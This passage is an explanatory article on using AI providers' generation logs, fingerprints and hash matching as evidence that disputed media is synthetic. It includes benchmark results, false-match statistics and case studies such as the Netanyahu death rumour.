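# AI providers' generation logs as evidence that media is synthetic

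## What a generation log is and what it would have to prove

A generation log is a record of the images, video, audio or text produced by a generative AI system, kept by the company that runs it (the provider). The log may hold full copies of those outputs or only short codes computed from them, usually with a time for each and sometimes the customer's account. Because a provider can in principle look up a disputed file, its log could serve as evidence for judges, journalists and others who must decide whether a picture or recording is synthetic.

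On September 1, 2025, the Instagram account Washingtonianprobs posted a video of the White House. In it, a person in white pants steps onto a second-floor windowsill and drops what looks like a black plastic bag, and later someone throws out something long and white (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). A White House official told TIME that this was a contractor doing maintenance while the president was away. Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the clip was probably AI-generated, saying that the windows do not open. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, detected no watermark and found the shadows physically consistent (Newsday, 2025).

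Farid was working from the file. A provider could instead have searched its log for an output that looked like the clip. A matching entry that dated the video to the Sunday before the post and gave the model, the account and the typed instruction (the prompt) would have largely vindicated Trump. If every provider had searched and found nothing, Trump's claim would look weaker, but how much weaker depends on how many video generators keep no searchable record. Neither TIME nor Newsday reports that anyone asked a provider to look.

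### What an entry may hold

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, publishes the layout of one such record. Its fields, listed in *Get history item*, include the item's ID, the time it was created, the request ID, the voice, the model and the text turned into speech. Another field gives the category of voice, which distinguishes a stock voice from a clone of somebody's voice. A customer retrieves the item by its ID, which works for looking up past work but doesn't help a stranger who has a recording and wants to know whether ElevenLabs made it.

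For the stranger's purpose, the log needs something to compare with the disputed file. A full copy of the output would work. An exact hash, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file changes, would work only while the file stays exactly as the system made it. The usual choice for pictures and sound is a fingerprint, a code computed from how a file looks or sounds, which is meant to stay nearly the same after small changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes fingerprinting, which condenses the content into a descriptor, from logging, which records each instance of generation. Either one lets a provider check a file against what its system has made, and the term generation log covers both.

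Providers may differ on whether an entry also holds the user's input, which for many generators can include an uploaded picture as well as a prompt. Sora, OpenAI's video app until it closed in April 2026, let people turn photographs of family and friends into videos, as OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains. A provider could keep the photograph with the video. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the marking rules of the EU's AI Act, makes fingerprinting and logging optional. But providers that adopt either must confine it to output data, and the Code explicitly makes no general commitment to keep prompts. A log that followed the Code would hold less than the ElevenLabs record does.

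### Four questions in one dispute

"Is it real?" usually bundles together several things that a person might want to know about a disputed file:

- Did this provider's system produce the file?
- Who asked for it?
- Does it derive from a real recording?
- Did the event it shows happen?

A log bears directly on whether the provider's system produced a file, but investigators may need to ask this about each part of the file separately. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Tencent, gives the hypothetical example of a newsroom trying to judge a video that has been reposted several times. Some of the footage may have come from a camera and the rest from a generator, with a new soundtrack added. If the pictures came from a phone and the voice from a speech generator, a video company would find nothing in its log, while a speech company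 might find the whole soundtrack. Both results would be correct, but a newsroom that asked only the video company would not learn that the voice was synthetic.

If a log entry includes an account, it also directly records which customer requested the file. That customer may be a business whose app passes on requests from many people, in which case the business's own records would be needed to identify the person who made the request. The person who generated a clip may also not be the one who posted it.

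It is harder to establish whether the file derives from a real recording, because that depends on the input. If somebody made a Sora video from a family photograph, a match in the log would show that Sora produced the video, but not that the faces and the room came from a camera. If the uploaded photograph were also on record, an examiner could compare it with the video and see what the system had added. Without the photograph, the log would not help answer this question.

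A generation log can help only indirectly to establish whether an event happened. In September 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a clip of Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and admitting that "things are bad". Lead Stories concluded in *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) that AI had made the video, and also that Vance did ask for "another chance" at a summit. A provider's log could have supported the finding about the video, but only ordinary reporting could establish what Vance said at the summit. If a clip is the sole reason for believing that something happened, showing that the clip is synthetic removes that reason but doesn't prove that the event never happened.

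*To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) cites human rights organizations for the view that most visual misinformation consists of unaltered images with false stories attached. No generator made those images, so no log has an entry for them, even though the stories are false.

### Debunking and authenticating

People could bring a generation log into a dispute for two opposite purposes. One is debunking: a search finds a record, and the record shows that the file is synthetic. The other is authenticating: a search finds no record, and somebody offers that absence in support of the claim that the file is real. (Lawyers use "authentication" more narrowly, for the step of showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is.)

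A rumor in March 2026 called for evidence both that one video was synthetic and that others were real. During the war with Iran, social media users claimed that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17. One video of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble showed signs of AI generation: two workers seemed to merge, and another vanished. When Netanyahu then gave a televised briefing, users insisted that a hand in it had six fingers and that the briefing was AI. Netanyahu responded with a video from a coffee shop, and some people called that fake too.

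One provider could debunk the rubble video by finding one record, but authenticating the coffee shop video from logs would require every provider whose system might have made it to search and find nothing. PolitiFact's fact-checkers had better evidence, because the shop had posted its own images of the visit and a video of its interior from September 2025 showed the same beams and shelves.

The rumor also illustrates the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake because convincing fakes exist. Trump described it when talking about the window video: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." He may simply have believed the clip was fake, so his remark doesn't settle whether the window video is itself an example. But anyone can make this excuse with little effort, while answering it takes work. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the Citizen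 Lab, which studies digital threats, said in an interview excerpted in its *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it." Before the US midterm elections, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts worried that voters would begin to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes.

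Answering a liar means authenticating, and there a provider's log has only an absence to contribute.

### How a log differs from watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes an encoder that changes the file too slightly for a person to notice and a decoder that later extracts the signal, even from an altered copy. The signal may carry facts about the file's origin or just a reference number for looking them up. OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). That October, Lead Stories' fact-check *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026)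 relied on a SynthID signal that OpenAI's checking tool found in the clip. The signal would have been there even if OpenAI had kept no record of making the video. With a log, the provider holds the evidence and the file carries nothing extra, so, as Collomosse and Parsons point out about fingerprints, there is nothing in the file to strip out.

Signed metadata is information about a file's origin, attached to the file under a digital signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and many products show the result to users as "Content Credentials". The attached record, called a manifest, contains assertions about who or what made the file and how, and may list "ingredients", the earlier files used to make it. The signer's software computes an exact hash of the content, combines it with the assertions and signs the whole with a secret key.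 Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash, and the check fails if somebody has altered the content or the assertions. The sample result on OpenAI's *Content provenance* page shows the issuer, the model and the time of generation, all taken from the manifest. A log entry would hold much the same facts, so the manifest is a little like an extract from the log that travels with the file until an upload or a screenshot separates them.

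Unlike a generator's log, signed metadata can provide positive evidence that a photograph came from a camera. Camera makers including Leica, Nikon and Canon have built C2PA signing into some models. Young and colleagues add that valid provenance data does not prove the content true, and that trust in the data depends on trust in the signer.

A detector is software that guesses from a file's features whether the file is synthetic, without needing a mark or a record. Jia and colleagues describe how the methods developed. Early detectors looked for unusual frequency patterns and for traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a coarse image into a fine one. Some later detectors have a generative model rebuild the picture and measure the difference, because rebuilding tends to change generated images and camera images differently. A detector estimates how closely a file resembles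 the kinds of synthesis in its calibration data, whereas a log search compares the file with particular outputs and returns one dated item or nothing. The advantage of detectors is that anyone can run one on any file without a provider's cooperation. Two teams ran detectors on the Netanyahu footage. Farid's company found no sign of AI in the coffee shop video, and two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

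### Who can search

The tools that providers describe to the public look for marks in or on the file. OpenAI's public checking page accepts an image, an audio file or a PDF and looks for signals such as C2PA metadata and SynthID. When it finds neither, OpenAI declines to conclude anything. OpenAI also warns on its help page that a positive result does not confirm that an image is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. OpenAI mentions no search of past outputs on the public page. It did have such a search for Sora, using reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to the app, but it called those tools internal. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* also lists "internal detection tools" for judging whether a video or recording came from the company's products.

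Adobe has come closer to opening its records. Collomosse and Parsons, who worked there, report that the company fingerprints many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator so that it can restore an image's signed metadata if it goes missing. They also describe a browser extension that reads the watermark in an image on a web page, uses the reference number to fetch the stored manifest, and compares the manifest's fingerprint with the image. An outsider can reach a stored record this way, but only when the image has a watermark that points to it. Collomosse and Parsons think that searching by fingerprint for every image that lacks metadata would raise problems of scale and privacy.

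Under the European Commission's Code, signatories must offer a detection mechanism for each marking technique they implement, with free and unlimited access for media organizations, fact-checkers and law enforcement. The Code lists fingerprinting and logging among its marking techniques. Read literally, this means a signatory that chose to keep a log for this purpose would have to let newsrooms check files against it. The Code does not specify how such a check would work, and a provider can avoid the requirement by not using logging as a marking technique.

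## How a disputed file is matched to a log

Suppose a provider has logged 10 billion images, which a generator making 30 million a day would produce in eleven months. A newspaper receives a picture through a messaging app and asks the provider whether its system made it. The provider can only compare the picture with what it chose to store when it generated each image.

### Recording each output

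When the generator finishes an image, the provider's software computes an exact hash, a fingerprint or both and stores them in the log entry, sometimes with the image itself. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video. It puts the cost of fingerprinting a million images with PDQ, a method from Meta, at about $1.29. A PDQ fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the fingerprints for 10 billion images would fit in 320 gigabytes.

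The provider needs to fingerprint the version that the customer receives, because adding a watermark afterward may change the fingerprint. When Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked images, 62.0% of them no longer matched their unmarked originals under the ISCC Image-Code, an international standard. Under PDQ, 0.3% no longer matched.

The provider must also be able to compute the same code for a file later, perhaps on a different machine. One older method gave different codes for 89% of the same files on a server and a laptop, because their processors handled the arithmetic differently. PDQ gave the same codes on both.

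### Why an exact hash fails

An exact hash such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit value from all the bytes in a file. Two different files have practically no chance of sharing a value, even in a log of 10 billion files. If the newspaper had the same file the generator produced, a lookup by exact hash would find it in the log at once.

The newspaper probably doesn't have that file, because messaging apps often recompress pictures to save data. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of patterns and rounds off the strength of each pattern. Compressing the picture again rounds those strengths differently, so a pixel with a brightness of 143 may come back as 142. Nobody can see the difference, but it changes the exact hash.

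A screenshot preserves nothing of the original file, because the phone saves a new picture of its own display, at the display's resolution and perhaps with a caption and buttons around the image. The provider also cannot search its log for a near match to an exact hash, since the hash of even a recompressed copy is no closer to the original's than the hash of an unrelated file.

### How a simple fingerprint works

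The simplest fingerprints record an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. To compute one of these, called an average hash, software shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares and finds their average brightness. It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, producing a 64-bit code.

An example with four squares shows why the code survives recompression. If their brightnesses are 200, 180, 60 and 40, the average is 120 and the code is 1100, with a 1 for each square brighter than the average. Recompression might change the values to 198, 183, 61 and 38, but the code would still be 1100. Brightening the whole picture by 20 would also raise the average by 20, so the code would stay the same. Cropping can change the code because each square then covers a different part of the scene. The values might become 190, 70, 50 and 120, with an average of 107.5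 and a code of 1001.

The software compares two codes by counting the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. The distance between 1100 and 1001 is 2, because the second and fourth bits differ. A distance of zero means that the codes are identical, but the pictures may still be different.

The more common pHash and PDQ methods describe a small gray version of the picture as a sum of wave patterns instead of using squares. They keep the broad patterns, which carry the overall layout, and record whether each one's strength is above the median. PDQ starts from a version of 64 by 64 pixels and keeps 256 bits. Compression mostly damages fine detail, which hardly affects the code, but cropping still changes the code because it shifts the whole layout.

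### Learned embeddings

A neural network can produce a fingerprint that tolerates cropping better. The network turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar pictures similar embeddings. The search software compares two embeddings by treating each as a direction in space and measuring the angle between them. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, learned to give nearly the same embedding to a picture and to a cropped, blurred or recolored version of it.

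Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, turned DINOv2's output into a 96-bit code called DinoHash by reducing its 768 numbers to 96 and keeping only the sign of each. These codes can be compared by Hamming distance and suit a method for searching encrypted logs.

General-purpose image networks respond to what a picture shows, so they may place two different photographs of the same object close together. Copy detectors are networks trained to place an altered copy near its original and every other picture further away. This difference matters when searching a generator's log, because many customers may type nearly the same prompt and receive pictures that resemble one another without being copies.

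Some researchers use "fingerprint" differently, to mean the faint traces that a generator leaves in all its images. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the traces in a disputed picture with those in one, five or ten sample images from each generator. This method can suggest which model made a picture, but it doesn't search the model's past outputs for that picture.

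### Choosing a cutoff

A search of a log always returns a nearest record, even if the provider never made the picture. The provider therefore needs a cutoff, the largest distance at which it will treat a record as a match.

Singhi and colleagues use a standard calculation for how often unrelated pictures would pass. In an ideal code each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other bits are, so the codes of two unrelated pictures agree only as often as two series of coin tosses would. For a 64-bit code and a cutoff of t differing bits, the chance that an unrelated picture passes is

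p = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,t)] ÷ 2^64

C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 64 bits differ. If the provider accepts up to 8 differing bits, the sum in the brackets is about 5.13 billion and p is about 1 in 3.6 billion. A single search compares the newspaper's picture with 10 billion records, so the provider should expect about 2.8 chance matches. Around 94% of searches for pictures it never made would return at least one match.

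If it accepts at most 4 differing bits, the sum falls to 679,121 and the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.0004, or roughly one chance match per 2,700 searches.

The tighter cutoff misses more copies. The table gives the results for 10 billion ideal records, assuming that light recompression flips each bit of the code with a probability of 5% and that a heavier alteration flips each bit with a probability of 10%.

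| Differing bits accepted | Expected chance matches per search | Lightly altered copies found | Heavily altered copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | 78% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.045 | 96% | 54% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 99.6% | 81% |
| 10 | 100 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If the codes were ideal, a provider could avoid this problem by making them longer. With 256 bits, it could accept up to 64 differing bits, a quarter of the total, and expect a chance match about once in 400,000 searches.

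Real codes are much worse at telling pictures apart than random bits would be, because skies tend to be bright and at the top, products sit in the middle of white backgrounds, and one bit of a code often predicts its neighbors. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, gives examples of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit pHash codes differed by a single bit. One group consisted of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Another consisted of a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card.

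Kazempourradi and colleagues found no cutoff for 64-bit pHash at which only one in 100 million comparisons between unrelated pictures would pass. Even accepting only identical codes let too many unrelated pictures through. Ideal 64-bit codes would coincide once in 18 quintillion comparisons. If the newspaper's provider had the same rate of false matches, each search of its 10 billion records would return at least 100 unrelated pictures with exactly the same code. The test used product photographs, which look more alike than most pictures, so a more varied log might produce fewer false matches.

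### What the image tests found

For their main image test, Kazempourradi and colleagues built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. They altered 2,000 of these pictures in 35 ways each, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text. They applied the same alterations to about 1,500 unregistered pictures, then used half of these to set each method's cutoff and the other half to check it. At the main setting, one in 10 million comparisons between unrelated pictures would pass, or about one chance match per hundred searches of a registry that size.

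The results below are averages over all the alterations. A search could rank the right original first and still miss it if the similarity fell below the cutoff.

| Method | Type | Right original ranked first | Ranked first and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, 64 bits | simple fingerprint | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| PDQ, 256 bits | simple fingerprint | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| DinoHash, 96 bits | embedding reduced to bits | 76.9% | 23.7% |
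| DINOv2-B | general embedding | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD (ResNet-50) | copy detector | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | copy detector | 91.9% | 75.5% |

False-match rates calculated from the ideal coin-toss formula can be far off, as DinoHash shows. Singhi and colleagues processed its 96 bits to make them independent, then used the formula to calculate the rate. With a cutoff based on real pictures, the search accepted fewer than a quarter of the altered copies, although it ranked the right original first for more than three quarters.

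The averages depend heavily on the mix of alterations. Almost every method still worked well after compression, resizing and color changes, which are what a messaging app typically does. After a crop that kept 70% of each side, PDQ ranked the original first in 0% of cases, compared with 91% for DINOv2-S, a smaller version of the general network, and 98% for SSCD. PDQ also fell to 0% after a rotation of 15 degrees.

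Screenshots were harder still. When a picture was inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first in only 18% of cases, and the simple fingerprints never did. The method computes one fingerprint for the whole screenshot, most of which describes the app. A provider could probably find many of these originals by cropping the screenshot to the picture before searching, though the benchmark didn't test that.

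The size of a large log limits how far these numbers carry over to it. To keep chance matches to one search in a hundred among 10 billion records, the provider would need a false-match rate of about one in a trillion comparisons. The strictest rate the benchmark could measure was one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times looser. Tightening the rate from one in 10 million to one in 100 million lowered DINOv2-S from 61.2% to 57.1% and SSCD from 71.2% to 69.7%. These drops are not enough to predict with any confidence how much further the scores would fall at one in a trillion.

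Near-copies also make matching harder. The catalog contained many, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, and the researchers had removed or grouped them before setting the cutoffs. When they counted near-copies as separate items instead, they had to tighten the cutoffs so much that no method found more than 23.6% of the altered copies, even when they allowed one false match per hundred searches. A generator that offers several variations on each picture would fill its log with groups of near-copies. The provider could treat each group as one item, but a match would then identify the group with more confidence than the individual picture.

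### Sound and video

Audio fingerprints usually track how energy is spread over pitch and time. The audfprint program, for example, finds the strongest peaks in a recording and stores their spacing. If many peaks in a disputed clip line up with those in a stored recording at the same time offset, the clip probably comes from that recording. Because the peaks are spread along the recording, a short excerpt can be enough for a match.

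Kazempourradi and colleagues tested six audio methods on an index of 6,350 recordings, mostly music with some read speech, aiming for one false match in a hundred searches. A neural music fingerprint called NMFP found 86.2% of the altered recordings, the widely used Chromaprint 70.4% and audfprint 66.0%. Chromaprint ranked the right recording first for every five-second excerpt from a 30-second track and every ten-second excerpt of speech. The speech result is encouraging for disputes over cloned voices.

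Changes of pitch and speed reduced matching accuracy much more. When the pitch was raised by two semitones, Chromaprint ranked the right recording first 1% of the time and NMFP 6%. Many people change the speed or pitch of clips for fun, so a provider would encounter such changes even when nobody was trying to evade a search.

A common way to match video is to fingerprint frames at intervals and count how many match. The vPDQ method computes one PDQ code for each second of video, and scores a stored clip by the share of the disputed clip's frames whose codes differ by at most 31 bits from a code in the stored clip. Other methods average the frames into one embedding for the whole clip. Frame-by-frame matching is better suited to mixed footage because it can locate the part that came from the log. In a test that inserted 2.5 seconds of a registered clip into other footage, matching individual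 frames with SSCD or DINOv2 recovered the inserted stretch almost exactly.

The video test was small, with 443 clips in the index, each five seconds long or less. Averaged SSCD embeddings ranked the right clip first 95.8% of the time, but only 54.3% of altered clips also passed the cutoff. The cutoff had to be high because clips from the same film had very similar averages. Even so, false matches exceeded the target of one in a hundred searches, occurring in 3.2% to 6.8% of searches on new clips, depending on the method. No method worked on a clip shrunk into a corner of another video, as is common in reaction videos.

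### Text

Text survives copying better than pictures do because copying and pasting preserves every character, so a provider could find a verbatim passage by searching for the exact words. Such a search would miss reworded passages. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions*, suggests letting search engines index the outputs of free AI models so that people can find matching text, while acknowledging that this would reduce privacy.

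In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs and tried it on several detectors, each set to flag 1% of human writing. DetectGPT, a leading detector at the time, caught 70.3% of the passages from one language model before rewording and 4.6% afterward. The researchers then proposed that providers store every output and compare a disputed text with all of them.

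One study tested two ways of comparing texts. The first used embeddings of meaning, and the second used BM25, a formula long used in search engines, which scores shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. In a pool of 9,000 outputs from three models, BM25 caught 95.2% of the most heavily reworded passages from one of the models, while embeddings caught 75.4%. Names and unusual terms probably survive rewording, which would favor BM25.

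The researchers then searched databases of 15 million outputs, still allowing 1% false positives. They found 97.3% of reworded passages when the outputs imitated books from Project Gutenberg and 80.4% when they imitated Wikipedia, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with one million outputs. Passage length mattered more than database size. The search found fewer than a quarter of passages that were 20 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), and results leveled off at about 50 tokens. Many social media posts would therefore be too short, though a disputed paragraph would be long enough.

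Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take only 5 terabytes a month. They wrote that a 1% false positive rate was probably too high in practice. By their account, a popular service may answer millions of queries a day, so their largest database might have held only a few days of such a service's output.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a later result in which five rounds of rewording cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. It was unclear whether the reworded text kept its original meaning.

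### OpenAI's search for Sora videos

OpenAI's internal search for Sora videos is the clearest public example of a provider searching its own outputs. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the search worked "with high accuracy" and built on successful systems for ChatGPT images and the first version of Sora. OpenAI repeated the wording in March 2026.

Neither statement gives a number. The percentages in the Sora 2 system card measure how well OpenAI's filters blocked prohibited content, such as 95.1% of violence and gore in one test. OpenAI reported no rate of false matches or missed copies for the search tools, and it didn't say how many videos the tools searched or which alterations they could handle.

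"High accuracy" could describe a search that finds nearly every unaltered download, or one that also finds cropped reposts with captions. The benchmark results suggest that these searches would perform very differently, so an outsider could not tell from the phrase how much weight to give a particular result.

### Review by a person

After the cutoff has narrowed 10 billion records to a few candidates, somebody at the provider has to look at them, though software can do part of this work. Kazempourradi and colleagues added a second check that tested whether distinctive points, such as corners, lined up in both pictures. Requiring 12 matching points cut DINOv2-S's false matches from 180 to 104 in 26,820 searches and lost less than one percentage point of the true ones. The remaining false matches were largely near-copies, which shared the same corners. Eliminating false matches in the calibration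 set required 278 matching points, which reduced the share of altered copies found to 20.6%.

Young and colleagues, in their report for Microsoft, recommend manual review because fingerprints are not unique. A search may return several candidates, and two plainly different pictures can share a code (a hash collision). A person may notice what the software misses, for instance that two pictures show the same ring with different stones.

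These are among their reasons for calling fingerprinting "not a viable path to high-confidence validation", though they still consider it valuable for manual forensics in high-risk cases. By high confidence they mean that the file is an exact copy of the one the provider signed, with its stated origin unchanged. They examined 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Twenty gave high confidence, and all 20 relied on an exact hash recorded in signed metadata. A fingerprint match on its own fell into the lowest confidence class. They suggest keeping such results out of public checking tools but making them available to forensic investigators.

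A fingerprint could hardly meet that standard, since it is designed to ignore small changes. Young and colleagues point out that a small edit may leave the fingerprint intact while changing what the picture means. The benchmark supports this. When an edit covered 1% of a picture, SSCD still matched it to the original in 99% of cases, and one altered number on a sign could easily be smaller than that. However, the newspaper wants to know whether the provider's system made the picture, which is a less demanding question than Microsoft's. A recompressed copy would be as useful for that as the original file.

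A reviewer needs a viewable copy of the logged file to judge a candidate match. If the log holds only fingerprints, the reviewer can see that two codes differ by, say, 5 bits but can't tell a true copy from an unrelated image with a similar code. Even small copies take far more space than fingerprints. At 20 kilobytes each, thumbnails of 10 billion images would take up 200 terabytes, more than 600 times as much as the PDQ codes. Video needs more storage still, because the provider may need a code for every frame and another for the soundtrack. Young and colleagues count the expense of storage among the main obstacles to fingerprinting at scale.

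A provider may be unable to switch to a better fingerprint later, because it can't compute a new code from an old one and would need the original outputs. A log of full copies avoids this problem and lets the reviewer see what has changed since the file left the generator. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by lining up edited pictures with their stored originals and marking the pixels that differed. On a scale where 1 means that the software marked exactly the edited area, simple subtraction scored 0.75 overall. Replaced text was the easiest to locate, at 0.93. Objects that a neural network had painted out were the hardest, at 0.56, since a good repair of a plain background changes few pixels.

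Full copies would also let the reviewer check candidates that score below the cutoff. In the benchmark, SSCD ranked the right original first for 92.9% of altered pictures, but only 71.2% passed the cutoff. A person who looked at the top candidate every time might have recognized many of the rest. In a log of 10 billion pictures, far more could outrank the right one, so the reviewer would probably have to check a longer list.

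## What a match proves and what a missing match does not

Once a reviewer has checked the candidates, the provider reports either a match or nothing. A judge or an editor then has to decide how far that should change their opinion of the file. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of synthetic files that would produce the result divided by the share of real files that would. A ratio above 1 favors "synthetic", a ratio below 1 favors "real", and a ratio of 1 does not favor either.

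A test can have high accuracy and still be worthless as evidence. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that called every image fake would be right 79% of the time, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, because it would call every real image fake too.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a newsroom thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or synthetic. Suppose also that 40% of synthetic clips have a record that providers can search, that the search finds 90% of those records, and that one real clip in 1,000 falsely matches a record.

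Out of 1,000 synthetic clips, 400 have a record and the search finds 360 of them. Out of 1,000 real clips, one matches, so the likelihood ratio of a match is 360. Of the 361 clips that match, 360 are synthetic, so a match raises the probability that a clip is synthetic from 50% to about 99.7%.

The search finds no match for 640 of the synthetic clips and 999 of the real ones. Since 640 of these 1,639 clips are synthetic, the absence of a match lowers the probability that a clip is synthetic only from 50% to about 39%.

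Poor coverage weakens a missing match as evidence much more than it weakens a match. If only 10% of synthetic clips had a searchable record, a match would still raise the probability that a clip is synthetic to 98.9%, but finding no match would lower it only to 48%.

Even odds that an image is AI-generated may be the wrong starting estimate. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected posts on X, from 2021 to January 2026, to which users had attached notes calling them misleading. Among 66,135 entries about images, 60.2% involved authentic pictures with false captions, 23.3% edited pictures and 16.3% AI-generated ones. The AI-generated share was about 1.6 times as large among the most viral posts, which suggests a starting figure nearer 25% for an image that has spread widely. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *What's the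 harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Neither figure comes from court cases, where the mix may be quite different.

The example's false-match rate has to include every way a real clip could come back as a match, including mistakes made after the search. Google's watermark checks show how such mistakes can happen. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an altered photograph of a crying activist that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported that the image carried marks of Google's AI tools, but in a third test it reported that the image was not made with Google's AI. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found Gemini apparently mixing up results within a single chat. If such faults made one real clip in 100 come back as a match, the ratio would fall from 360 to 36, and a match would give a 97% probability that the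 clip is synthetic.

Showing that false matches are rare also requires a large test. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran 200 real images through OpenAI's public checker, which flagged none. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate still extends to 1.83%. To show a rate below one in 1,000 by the same method, a provider would need to test about 3,700 real files with no false matches.

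### Generated pictures and edited photographs

Many AI companies also offer editing, and somebody who sharpens a genuine photograph in a provider's editor creates a log entry for it. The example so far leaves out such matches because it assumes that real clips match only by accident.

Whether the result counts as synthetic depends on the dispute. Jia and colleagues at Tencent propose calling a file synthetic only when a generative step materially changes the property in question. Sharpening a photograph of a car crash doesn't affect how many cars were in it, but it may matter a great deal if the question is what a license plate read, because the software may have invented the letters.

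This problem came up with the coffee shop video of Netanyahu. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that a detector from the company Hive classified the video as AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. If someone had applied that blur in a generator that logs its outputs, a search of its logs would have returned a true match even though the video was genuine.

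Suppose, then, that people have sharpened or retouched one real clip in 50 in a provider's editor, and that the search finds all of those records. Out of 1,000 real clips, about 21 now match instead of one. The likelihood ratio falls from 360 to about 17, and a match gives about 94% instead of 99.7%. The effect is much larger when the starting probability is low:

| Probability before the search | After a match, no edited clips | After a match, one real clip in 50 edited | After no match |
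|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 98.6% | 77% | 11% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 85% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 94% | 39% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 85% |

One in 50 is a guess, but it isn't unreasonably high. If one in ten of the edited pictures that Chrysidis and colleagues counted had passed through an editor that keeps a log, those alone would be 2.8% of the pictures that AI did not generate.

A log of outputs alone can't show whether AI generated a picture or retouched a photograph, because the entries for both hold the same kinds of facts. Watermarks have the same limitation. Google told Full Fact that its watermark can't show whether AI generated a whole image or modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

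Software that fills this gap by guessing can be badly wrong. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Google's tools to generate a picture of President Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini identified the picture as a real photograph of the two men to which AI had added Grimace, but no such photograph existed.

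The opposite error is worse for the person in the picture. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians denied it. Google updated the tool. Even if the label had been correct, readers could not have told from it whether a scene was fabricated or just brightened.

If the provider also kept the uploaded picture, an examiner could see what the system had changed. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where in a picture the edits fall and, when possible, small copies of the inputs. If a dispute concerned a man's hand, a court with a record of the edited region could disregard a change to the sky. Some generators redraw the whole picture for one small change, so the provider may need the uploaded picture to find the edited region by comparing pixels.

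An uploaded picture may itself be synthetic. Somebody could generate a scene with one company's system and sharpen it with another's. The second company would then hold an input that looks like an ordinary photograph, and its log would record the edit correctly without showing where the scene came from.

A simpler measure would be to record only whether the request included an upload. If the log entry for a matched picture showed that the customer had supplied only text, the scene couldn't have come from a photograph the customer took. This would settle many cases without storing anyone's photographs. It would help little with a video made from a family picture, which has real faces and generated movement. It would also go beyond the output data to which the European Commission's Code limits logging.

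If a newspaper printed the picture on Monday and the provider's matching record dates from Wednesday, the system didn't originate it. Most likely somebody uploaded the published picture and the provider logged the system's output, so a match should always prompt a search for earlier copies.

### Records older than the event

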